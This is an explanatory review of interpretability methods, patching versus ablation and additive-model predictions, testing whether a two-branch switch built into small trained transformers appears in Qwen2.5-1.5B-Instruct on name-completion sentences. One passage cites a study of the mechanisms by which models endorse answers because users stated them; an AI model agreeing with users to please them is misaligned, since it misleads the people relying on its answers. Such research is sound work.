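# Can a structure designed in small neural networks be found in pretrained, instruction-tuned language models?

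## Small designed networks, pretrained models and the tools for comparing them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying which of its internal components take part in a computation and what each one contributes. Much of their most detailed knowledge comes from networks of a few layers, built or trained to contain a particular mechanism. The language models that people use have billions of parameters, learned mostly from ordinary text, and nobody specified what mechanisms they should contain. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to find out whether a mechanism known from a small network also exists in a large one.

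Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, trained four-layer networks on a synthetic recall task. Each input lists pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and one more token. Under one marker, the network has to look up that token as it stands, and under the other, it has to undo a fixed substitution first. A network that gets both right must contain some kind of switch between two branches. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, then looked for the same kind of structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that Alibaba trained independently of both papers.

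### The parts of a transformer

The small designed networks and the pretrained models are both transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what the layers do next in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector at each position is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

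Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At position i it computes a query vector q from the residual stream there, and at every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds up the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and writes it into the stream at position i. Queries and keys therefore settle where information comes from, while values and the output matrix settle what arrives. The other kind of component, the MLP, works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second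 matrix.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every head, every MLP and the original token vector. A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the stream, so the terms add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed. These terms measure direct contributions, but a head in an early layer also changes the input of every component after it. Measuring that indirect influence requires intervening on the head and rerunning the network.

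The networks differ greatly in how many parts there are to search. Khemais's small networks have 16 attention heads and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is still widely studied, has 144 heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 336 heads, 28 MLPs and a residual stream 1,536 numbers wide.

A circuit is a subset of these components, with their connections, that carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made this definition testable by treating the model as a graph, disabling every node outside the proposed circuit, and observing the output. A circuit can pass this test without being the smallest one that does, and most papers that report a circuit don't claim that it is the smallest.

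### What "designed" can mean

In the strictest sense, a designed network is one whose weights a person has written. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes such a network, which labels a sentence using labelled examples earlier in the prompt. The transformer has three layers and no MLPs, and its residual stream consists of named blocks, such as one for the class of a sentence and one for the identity of a label. The structure of a hand-built network is known in advance, as is that of a network that a compiler generates from a short program. A hand-built network shows that certain parts, wired in a certain way, are enough for the behaviour. Gao and Gao note that this leaves open whether training would ever produce them.

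Designing only the task and leaving the weights to training gives less certainty about the network's structure. The designer of Khemais's recall task knows that a successful network must treat the two markers differently, but not which heads or MLPs will do this. Khemais had to search for them in each of five separately trained networks, and found that one relied on only two components while the others used more.

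The word can also refer to an algorithm on paper. Wang and colleagues wrote down a three-step procedure for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to": find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The procedure gives the right answer, but other procedures might too, so it remains a hypothesis about an existing model until someone tests it against the network's internals.

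An emergent circuit has no designer in any of these senses. The circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small arose because completing such sentences correctly makes text a little easier to predict. A researcher who finds an emergent circuit has no known design to check it against.

### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token of a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on examples of requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers often add reinforcement learning or training on comparisons between better and worse answers, for which direct preference optimisation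 (DPO) is a common method. All the training after pretraining is called "post-training".

A structure found in an instruction-tuned model may thus come from the pretraining text, from the tuning, or from the text with its strength later altered by the tuning. Repeating the intervention on the base model is one way to check, but a prompt that works on one model may not work on the other. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. The base version produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts because it could not parse the format's special markers.

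*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to study why models endorse an answer because the user has stated it. The comparison used wording without pronouns for both versions, because a base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user and "you" the model. The mechanism was already present in the base model. Tuning barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer, but it more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads, which carry the stated opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a normalised logit scale.

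Other comparisons also find that tuning preserves more of a model's circuits than it replaces. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three model families, tuning preserves the circuit that arbitrates between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) repeated its search for important heads after DPO and recovered seven of the eight that mattered most in the starting model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, finds less overlap. Base and tuned versions share about 64 to 66 percent of their top-ranked connections, but the circuits for low and high numbers within a single model share only 66 to 71 percent, so tuning accounts for little of the difference. Most of this evidence concerns heads and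 connections, and may miss changes in the representations themselves. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which instruction tuning rotated the representations in the MLPs, and a list of important heads could stay the same through such a change.

### Patching and ablation on one pair of sentences

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small does it well: over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time. The task also lends itself to controlled comparison, because changing one word reverses the answer:

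- Sentence A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Sentence B: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A correct model gives a positive score on A and a negative score on B, which makes A and B a matched pair. The margin is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

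Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out, takes three runs. The experimenter runs the model on A and saves the output of every component, then runs it on B and records the score. In the third run the input is B again, but one component's output gives way to the output saved from A, and everything after it recomputes. The effect is usually expressed as a recovery,

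recovery = (patched score − score on B) / (score on A − score on B),

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it restored the full score of sentence A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is +4 on A and −4 on B. One late head contributes +3 on A and −1 on B, so the rest of the model contributes +1 and −3. If no later component's output depends on the head, patching the head's output from A into B replaces −1 with +3 and raises the score from −4 to 0, a recovery of 4/8 = 0.5.

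Ablation asks what happens without the component, and the answer depends on what takes its place. The table continues the invented example.

| Intervention on the head | What stands in for its output | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +4 | −4 |
| Patching | its output on the other sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | nothing | +1 | −3 |
| Mean ablation | its average output (worth +0.5) | +1.5 | −2.5 |
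| Resample ablation | its output on a randomly drawn sentence (worth −0.5) | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Weight edit | its output without one direction (worth +2 on A, −1 on B) | +2 | −3 |

Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes what varies, but the result depends on which sentences are averaged. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. Resample ablation inserts a value the head actually produces on some input, and experimenters average the effect over many draws. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat it as a form of patching and argue that patching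 between prompts tends to disturb the model less than zero or mean ablation does.

A weight edit changes the parameters, so it acts on every input. If W is the head's output matrix and u is a unit vector in its input space, replacing W by W(I − uuᵀ) removes the part of the head's output that comes from the input's component along u and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing all directions amounts to zero ablation of the head.

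On sentence B in the table, patching the head moves the score by 4 points, while zero-ablating it moves the score by only 1. Patching measures the difference between the head's contributions on the two sentences, and zero ablation measures its contribution on one of them. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other. For example, if a head added the same large amount on both sentences, patching it would show no effect, while zero-ablating it would show a large one.

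Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching, which can give different results. Denoising puts activations from the intact sentence into the altered one and tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts activations from the altered sentence into the intact one and tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. If the behaviour requires the right signal from two heads, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it, so only noising finds them. If either head is enough on its own, only denoising finds them.

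Real models also violate the assumption that later components don't react to an ablation. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the correct name only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, zero-ablating the invented head on sentence A would lower the score by only 0.9, although the head's true contribution is 3.

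Finally, a patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Sentence B changes both which name is the answer and where that name stands. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer but keeps it in first place, so this comparison misses a head that passes on only the answer's position. A component that responds to any sentence about giving appears in neither comparison. Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the subject either by swapping the name or by adding random noise to its vector, and the two methods picked out different sets of heads. With the logit difference as the measure, each method found only one of the three main name-copying heads already known in GPT-2 small, so failing to find a structure in one sweep is weak evidence that it is absent.

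### The case for small networks, and against

The argument for small designed networks is that much or all of their structure is already known, so one can apply a search method and count its mistakes. Task design can also make failures informative. In Khemais's recall task, each branch has its own characteristic wrong answer, so an ablation that destroys the switch produces a predictable wrong token as well as lower accuracy. The task has a vocabulary of ten tokens, so an explanation can aim to cover everything the network learned to do. IOI sentences, by contrast, are a small fraction of what a language model processes. Heads that look dedicated to names in those sentences may do something quite different on other text, and an experiment confined to IOI would not reveal this.

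This simplicity is also the main objection to generalizing from small networks. A network with one task has no competing uses for its components. Pretrained models are widely thought to store more features than their vectors have dimensions (superposition), so that many computations share the same heads and directions. A small network with capacity to spare may never need to share them. Khemais concedes that training networks to exhibit a clean two-branch conditional gives no evidence about mechanisms nobody built.

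A small network also has no expectations learned from text, and Gao and Gao show that it can therefore lack a component that pretrained models have. The pretrained models they studied contain a signal that turns on label lookup when any label has occurred twice in the prompt. Small transformers trained from scratch on a synthetic version of the task learned the lookup without the signal. Lookup was always correct in their training data, and the network had what Gao and Gao call "no prior to fall back on". The signal appeared once Gao and Gao changed the data so that lookup failed on prompts without a repeated label. They knew to make that change because they had already seen the signal in the pretrained models.

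## A two-branch conditional built into small transformers

Khemais combined the recall task with a mathematical model of a computation that switches between two branches, and derived from it three predictions about how a network should respond to patching and ablation. Researchers can look for these effects in a pretrained model, as well as for particular components. Both of Khemais's papers are single-author preprints.

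### The marker task

The recall task uses eight symbols, and each input lists three key-value pairs. With marker A, the network should look up the final token directly, and with marker B, it should undo the substitution first.

Suppose the input pairs a with f, c with b and d with h, the substitution turns a into c, and the final token is c. Marker A calls for the literal reading, so the key is c and the answer is b. Marker B calls for the inverted reading, which undoes the substitution, so the key is a and the answer is f. A network that had lost its switch would give the same answer under both markers, either b or f.

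All five networks that Khemais trained reached at least 95 percent accuracy under both markers. They lack the usual normalisation before the unembedding, so the difference between two logits is an exactly linear function of the final stream, apart from a constant.

To find the components that carry the switch, Khemais patched each of the 20 heads and MLPs in turn between inputs with different markers. He counted a component as a carrier if its average recovery was at least 0.25, and each network had two to four carriers. Khemais then took the differences between a carrier's outputs under the two markers, found the few directions that account for most of their variation, and edited the weights to remove those directions. Doing this for all the carriers removed only four to six directions per network.

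### The additive model

The mathematical model treats the final residual stream on input x as a sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ(x)vᵢ.

Each carrier i writes a fixed direction vᵢ, and the number αᵢ(x) says how strongly it does so on this input. F₀(x) is everything else in the stream. A linear function ψ and a constant b turn the stream into a score,

s(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b,

which in the marker task is the logit of the literal answer minus that of the inverted answer. A positive score selects branch A and a negative one branch B. Writing βᵢ = ψ(vᵢ) for the effect of one unit of carrier i on the score gives

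s(x) = ψ(F₀(x)) + b + Σᵢ βᵢαᵢ(x).

On a matched pair, a correct network has s(A) = gA > 0 and s(B) = gB < 0. Khemais calls both numbers margins, although a margin usually means correct answer minus rival, which would be positive on B too. The model also assumes that deleting one carrier leaves F₀ and the other carriers unchanged. Real transformers violate this assumption, and the third prediction concerns the resulting error.

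### Patching and ablation can disagree

Patching carrier i from input A into input B changes the score on B by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)), or βᵢ times the carrier's contrast between the two inputs. Ablating the carrier on B changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(B), which depends only on the carrier's level on B.

In an example with three identical carriers, β = 1, and α is 1 on input A and −1/2 on input B. With F₀ = 0 and b = 0.5, gA = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and gB = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.

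| Intervention | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | −1 |
| Patch one carrier from the other input | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ablate one carrier | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Ablate two carriers | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ablate all three carriers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Patching a single carrier into B raises the score by 1.5 and flips the answer. Ablating a single carrier raises it by only 0.5, so the answer stays correct. A researcher who used only patching would conclude that each carrier can flip the answer by itself, while one who used only single-carrier ablation would conclude that no carrier matters much.

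Khemais observed such a disagreement in another network trained on the marker task, where the search found only one carrier, the MLP in the first layer. Patching it gave a median recovery of 1.04 and changed the network's top answer on 85 percent of test pairs. With the weights edited to ablate it, the network still answered correctly on 57 percent of marker-B inputs. When it was wrong, it nearly always gave the literal reading, so the ablation had damaged the switch but not the ability to look up values.

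The additive model doesn't support Khemais's interpretation of the recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy. In the three-carrier example, one patch recovers 1.5 of the 4.5 points between the two scores, or a third, and more identical carriers would lower that fraction. Recovery can exceed 1 only if the rest of the network, taken together, pushes the two scores towards each other.

Replacing and deleting a component also have different effects in pretrained models. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared the two on factual recall in GPT-2 small, which completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the output of the first layer's MLP at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, the average squared change in the score was 2.3 times as large when they replaced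 this output as when they zeroed it. Among the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks, this MLP ranks ninth by zero ablation but first by Guo and colleagues' measure, which subtracts the effect of zeroing from that of replacement. They also found an early component in Qwen2.5-1.5B that standard measures underrate.

Factual recall isn't a two-branch conditional. As Khemais acknowledges, the formulas for patching and ablation hold for any network that adds up contributions and applies a linear readout to the sum. Disagreement between patching and ablation in a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that the model contains the designed switch.

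### Collapse onto one branch

The prediction about collapse is more specific to a switch. Suppose an experimenter ablates a set S of carriers. The removed mass

q(x) = Σ βᵢαᵢ(x), summed over the carriers in S,

is their total contribution to the score, so the score becomes s(x) − q(x). Khemais proves that both inputs of a matched pair end up exactly at the mean margin (gA + gB)/2 if and only if two conditions hold. The removed mass must be symmetric on the pair, meaning that q(A) = −q(B), so the ablation lowers the score on A by as much as it raises the score on B. And nothing outside S may contribute to the difference between the two scores.

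When both conditions hold, the network chooses the same branch for both inputs and gets exactly one of them wrong. The sign of the mean margin determines which branch it chooses. Since that sign doesn't depend on S, the network chooses the same branch for every set S that meets the conditions.

Ablating all three carriers in the example meets only the condition on the remaining contrast. The removed mass is 3 on A and −1.5 on B, which averages 0.75 instead of zero. Both inputs therefore end up with a margin of 0.5, which is 0.75 below the mean of 1.25 but still on the side of branch A. With a bias of −0.5, the margins would start at 2.5 and −2, with a mean of 0.25 on the side of branch A, and ablation would move both to −0.5, on the side of branch B.

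Khemais tested up to three sets of carriers in each of the five networks: the strongest carrier in the shallowest layer that had any, all the carriers in that layer, and all carriers. Before ablation, neither characteristic error occurred on the test inputs. The table gives the highest rate of each error across these sets.

| Network | Inverted answers under marker A | Literal answers under marker B |
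|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 47% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 4 | 87% | 20% |
| 5 | 93% | 98% |

According to Khemais, four of the networks collapse onto one branch but not the other. This fits networks 1 and 4 well, but in networks 2 and 3 no ablation produced either error on even half the inputs.

Network 5 collapsed to either branch, depending on what Khemais ablated. Removing one direction from a single head made it give the inverted answer on 93 percent of marker-A inputs, while marker-B inputs stayed 96 percent correct. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network gave the literal answer on 98 percent of marker-B inputs and answered almost all marker-A inputs correctly. If both ablated sets had met the conditions, they could not have produced opposite collapses. The larger ablation fails the symmetry condition badly, with an average removed mass of 6.3 logits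 in size against a mean margin of 4.2. As in the example with a bias of −0.5, the asymmetry was large enough to move both scores past zero.

No trained network will meet the two conditions exactly, so Khemais also derived a version with tolerances. Let q̄ be the removed mass averaged over the two inputs, and let Ψ be the difference between their scores that remains after the ablation in the additive model. The pair must then collapse onto the predicted branch if

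|(gA + gB)/2| > |q̄| + |Ψ|/2.

Khemais checked this criterion on 120 matched pairs for each of the 39 possible sets of carriers in the five networks. The criterion held in 10 percent of all cases, but the predicted collapse occurred in 44.5 percent, so the criterion failed to certify most of the collapses.

It is strict because the mean of a positive and a negative margin is usually small. Its median size was about 8 percent of the distance between gA and gB, whereas the median average removed mass was 14 percent of that distance and the median remaining contrast 21 percent. The criterion works better for ranking ablations: sets that met it more often also collapsed more pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.66. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

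### When one ablation changes another component

Within a layer, the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it. Ablating a head therefore changes what the MLP computes, contrary to the additive model. Let r be the stream after attention, η the part of it that the ablation removes, and g(r) the output of the MLP, including the normalisation before it. If the experimenter leaves the MLP intact, its output changes by

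Δ = g(r − η) − g(r) ≈ −Dg(r)η,

where Dg(r) is the matrix of derivatives of g at r. This interaction is thus roughly the removed vector multiplied by the MLP's local sensitivity. The error of the approximation is at most Λ‖η‖², where Λ bounds the curvature of g. If the experimenter ablates only the MLP, the head has already done its work, so η and Δ are zero.

Khemais later derived a formula for calculating Λ from the weights. It held in all 1,200 samples from the small networks, but gave values at least 650 times the largest curvature found there. The formula confirms that the error shrinks with the square of η, but estimates the error's size poorly.

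To test the prediction, Khemais compared the additive model's score for each ablation with the network's score after the actual weight edit, and used the largest gap over the tested inputs to measure the interaction. Across the 39 sets of carriers, this gap had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the share of inputs on which the additive model predicted the right answer. Some of that correlation follows from how Khemais defined the two quantities. The gap is the additive model's largest error in logits, and larger errors, whatever their cause, would tend to make more of its answers wrong.

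A sharper claim, that the additive model fails above a threshold interaction size, did not hold up. In the first 14 ablations, the model did well whenever the interaction was below about 6.8 logits and badly whenever it was above about 10, and no interactions fell in between. Khemais then applied this rule unchanged to all 39 sets, 25 of them new. Nine sets broke the rule, including six of the new ones, and seven fell in the range that had been empty. Khemais withdrew the threshold but kept the claim that larger interactions go with worse predictions.

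The formula for Δ also covers only a head and the MLP of its own layer, but 18 of the 39 sets span several layers. For those, Khemais split the total interaction into effects within each layer and a remainder between layers. The median sizes were 0.31 logits for the sum of the within-layer effects, 0.59 for the remainder and 0.30 for the total, so the two parts often cancelled. Ablating one head in layer 1 and one in layer 2 of network 1 gave a median within-layer sum of 3.85 logits but a total of 0.11, so the total could not have been predicted from the within-layer effects alone.

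Interactions in a pretrained model can be large enough to hide a component's role. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three heads that normally copy the correct name in GPT-2 small. This changed the margin, initially 2.57 logits, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. In the additive model, joint damage always equals that sum, as it does in the worked example when all three carriers are removed.

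In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar interaction term by comparing the two directions of patching. For one name-copying head in GPT-2 small, restoring its output on an altered sentence raised the score by 2.58 logits, but corrupting it on the intact sentence lowered the score by only 0.29. The difference of 2.28 is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. They also measured 129 small transformers that a compiler had generated from written programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair, because the compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. Networks with hand-specified weights can therefore make interventions look more additive than they are in a pretrained model, although Khemais's trained networks show that training on a designed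 task doesn't remove the problem.

But redundancy in GPT-2 small doesn't always involve interaction. Three of the backup heads that most resemble the main name-copying heads had about the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the main heads. These three behave like the carriers in the additive model. The effect of another backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the main heads were ablated.

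### A second conditional task

Khemais then trained one smaller network on a different conditional, to check that the results didn't depend on the fixed substitution. Given one marker, the network had to find a key's value, and given the other, a value's key. The network had three layers, three heads per layer and a stream 48 numbers wide, and it got at least 98 percent of answers right in each direction.

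At the original recovery threshold of 0.25, the search found only two carriers, both MLPs. Two carriers allow three ablations, too few to test a correlation, so Khemais lowered the threshold to 0.15, which gave four carriers and 15 ablations. Interaction and the accuracy of the additive model again had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.90). Enlarging the ablated set also reversed the direction of a collapse in eight cases, all on two of the 60 pairs tested.

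The second network more often gave answers that belonged to neither branch. After some joint ablations, up to 47.5 percent of its answers were neither the key nor the value. The score compares only those two, so it assigns an input to a branch even when the network answered with something else. This network chooses from 14 tokens, while a pretrained language model chooses from many thousands.

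## Looking for the two-branch conditional in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct

The marker networks contain a switch because their training task required one. Nobody trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on that task, so in his second paper Khemais first had to find a behaviour in it that resembles a choice between two branches. He chose four candidate behaviours before running the model, with five pairs of sentences for each. He counted a pair as clean if the model got both sentences right by more than 1 logit.

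IOI gave five clean pairs. Sentiment, where "loved" or "hated" should lead to a positive or a negative adjective, gave three. Identifying who left first gave two, and choosing the larger or smaller of two numbers gave none. Khemais continued with IOI alone, where the model's preferences are strong. For Mary and John, the score (the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John") was 8.20 on one sentence and −6.37 on the other. Because he fixed the candidates in advance, he can't have kept trying behaviours until one suited the theory. But he didn't use the five clean pairs from the other behaviours, so the whole test concerns one behaviour.

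### The search for a circuit

The model has 364 sites to search, one for each head and MLP. For each pair of sentences, Khemais ran a greedy search that adds one site at a time. At each step, it patches each remaining site in turn, together with those already chosen, and keeps the one that raises recovery most. He had decided beforehand to stop at six sites. He then made a second pass to remove any sites the circuit could do without, but found none, so each of the five circuits has six sites.

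Head 9 in layer 25 appears in all five circuits, and head 6 in layer 19 appears in four. The other 16 sites appear in at most three circuits each, and most of them in only one. If each search had picked six sites at random, the chance of any site appearing in all five would be less than one in a million, so the model evidently reuses the layer-25 head across different names. This reuse doesn't show that the head is part of a switch. The head is near the end of a 28-layer model and may only output a name that earlier components have selected, as the name-copying heads do in GPT-2 small. Khemais doesn't report what the head attends to.

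The sites found in only one circuit are harder to interpret. The search selected them for high recovery on one pair of sentences, and Khemais reports their recovery on that same pair. He doesn't patch the sites found for Mary and John in the sentences about Alice and Bob, which would show whether they belong to a general mechanism or work only for one pair. The standard for a carrier was also stricter in the marker networks, where each component had to pass the recovery threshold by itself, averaged over eight pairs.

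### Three measures on five pairs

Khemais next set the output of all six sites to zero, on each sentence separately, and let the later layers recompute. This ablation is much blunter than the one he used in the marker networks, where he removed a few directions. Zeroing a head in Qwen removes up to 128 directions, and zeroing an MLP can remove all 1,536.

The collapse ratio compares the distance between the two scores before and after:

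collapse ratio = |ablated score on A − ablated score on B| / |score on A − score on B|.

It is 0 if both sentences end up with the same score and 1 if the distance hasn't changed. The dissociation gap is the absolute difference between the recovery from patching all six sites and the effect of ablating them on sentence A. For the interaction, Khemais took the first head and the first MLP that the search had found, and measured how far the score dropped when he ablated the head (Δ_H), the MLP (Δ_M) and both together (Δ_HM):

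interaction = |Δ_HM − Δ_H − Δ_M| / (|Δ_H| + |Δ_M|).

| Pair | Collapse ratio | Recovery | Interaction | Dissociation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah/Tom | 0.168 | 0.999 | 0.066 | 0.546 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.224 | 0.963 | 0.327 | 0.489 |
| Mary/John | 0.245 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.678 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.396 | 0.673 | no MLP in circuit | 0.224 |
| Anna/Mike | 0.761 | 1.000 | no MLP in circuit | 0.852 |

Khemais calls this "a genuinely mixed result". He sees clear or partial collapse on four pairs and none on Anna/Mike, a dissociation on all five, and interactions that are at most suggestive. He also presents the test as his most direct evidence that the predictions aren't an artifact of training small networks to fulfil them. How strongly it supports this depends on whether a model without the designed structure would have produced similar numbers.

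### What a model without the switch would produce

Any model that completes IOI sentences correctly yields matched pairs, whatever its mechanism. IOI doesn't even require a switch between two operations. The two sentences in a pair differ only in that the names are swapped, so the same rule (output the name that occurs once) gives the right answer to both.

The dissociation gap is almost as undemanding. Let q(A) and q(B) again be the removed mass, here that of the six sites, and let D be the distance between the two original scores. In the additive model, patching the sites from A into B raises the score by q(A) − q(B), while ablating them on A lowers it by q(A). Khemais doesn't spell out how he scales the ablation effect. If he divides it by D, as he does for recovery, then

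dissociation gap = |q(B)| / D.

The gap is therefore zero only if the six sites together contribute nothing on sentence B. Sites selected because they carry the difference between two sentences will rarely meet that condition, whether or not there is a switch.

Khemais says he has no target value from the theory to compare the gaps with, but one can be derived from the additive model on this scale. When both conditions for collapse hold, q(A) is D/2 and q(B) is −D/2, so the gap is exactly 0.5. The gaps for Alice/Bob and Sarah/Tom are close to 0.5, and those for the other three pairs are not. Two close matches out of five are weak support, but the comparison is at least a test that could have failed.

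Taking the absolute value also discards the sign. Guo and colleagues kept the sign when they compared replacement with zeroing, and for the first layer's MLP in GPT-2 small, it depended on the task. Zeroing did more damage than replacement on IOI, but not on factual recall.

The collapse ratio is more informative, but it tests only one of the two conditions in the collapse theorem, that no contrast remains outside the ablated set. It doesn't test whether the ablation was symmetric, or whether both sentences ended up on the same branch. For Mary/John, a ratio of 0.245 leaves about 3.6 logits between the scores. If the ablation had been symmetric, the scores would be 2.7 and −0.9, each 1.8 logits from the mean margin of 0.9, and the model would still prefer the right name on both sentences. Khemais reports neither the ablated scores nor the model's answers after ablation, so the model may still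 have answered correctly in every case he counts as partial collapse.

A low ratio can also result from general damage. If the ablated model continued both sentences with "the" and gave the two names equally low probabilities, the ratio would be 0, even though the model had lost far more than the ability to choose between branches. In the marker task, the characteristic wrong answers distinguish the loss of that ability from general damage, but the IOI score includes only the two names.

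Khemais reports no random-set control. Zeroing six arbitrary heads and MLPs from the same layers might also bring the scores closer together, by an unknown amount. The median ratio of the five pairs, 0.245, is near the median remaining contrast of 0.21 in the marker networks, but the resemblance means little without a baseline for Qwen. Khemais measured the first figure directly and calculated the second from the additive model.

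### Full recovery without collapse

For Anna/Mike, one of the five pairs, patching the six sites transfers the whole difference between the sentences, but zeroing them removes only a quarter of it. Khemais counts this as a failure of collapse. But his first paper treats a successful patch with a weak ablation as the signature of redundancy, and Anna/Mike also has the largest dissociation gap. The same result therefore counts against the first prediction and for the second. If the theory allows this, it is hard to say what result in Qwen would have refuted it.

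The additive model itself is stricter. If patching a set of sites recovers a share r of the difference, everything outside the set accounts for 1 − r, and exactly that much must remain when the set is ablated. In the example with three identical carriers, patching one carrier recovers a third of the difference, and ablating it leaves two thirds. The model therefore implies

collapse ratio = |1 − recovery|.

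For Anna/Mike, this gives a predicted value of 0.000, but the measured value is 0.761. For Mary/John, Alice/Bob and Sarah/Tom, the predicted values are at most 0.037, but the measured values are between 0.168 and 0.245. Only Lucy/Sam, where the search recovered least, comes near its predicted value (0.327 against 0.396).

Redundancy among additive carriers can't explain Anna/Mike, because with a recovery of 1 the contributions from outside the circuit must cancel out. Something in the model has to respond differently to patching and to ablation. Candidates include backup heads and the normalisation before the unembedding, which the marker networks lack. Zeroing several sites can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up whatever is left.

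The two interventions also differ in how far they push the model from its usual state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is limited by how far the component's output moves, how far the rest moves, and how sharply the later computation curves in between. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between head rankings from the two directions of patching was 0.919 when the IOI sentences differed only by swapped names, but 0.509 when the altered sentence used unrelated names. Khemais patched between sentences with swapped names, the mild case, and then ablated by zeroing, which can move a component's output much further. A model could well look additive under this patching but not under zero ablation.

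### The cross-layer remainder

The interaction theorem covers a head and an MLP in the same layer, but none of the three head-MLP pairs that Khemais measured in Qwen share a layer. For Mary/John and Alice/Bob, the MLP is in layer 22 or 23 and the head is in layer 25, so ablating the head can't change what the MLP computes. For Sarah/Tom, the head comes first, but it is in layer 19 and the MLP is in layer 22.

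These measurements concern what Khemais calls the cross-layer remainder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score is 4. Ablating a head in an early layer lowers it to 3, and ablating a head in a later layer lowers it to 2. If the two effects simply added up, ablating both would give 1. But the later head reads a stream to which the early head has contributed. With the early head gone, the later one may contribute only 1.2 instead of 2, so removing it as well lowers the score from 3 to 1.8. The remainder is the difference between 1.8 and 1:

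remainder = s(both) − s(early only) − s(late only) + s(neither) = 1.8 − 3 − 2 + 4 = 0.8.

Each layer can affect only later layers, so the remainder comes entirely from the earlier ablation's effect on later computation. The remainder is zero if all the ablated components are in the same layer.

In the marker networks, the median remainder (0.59 logits) was about twice the median total interaction, and the remainder was larger than the total in 63 percent of 1,440 measurements.

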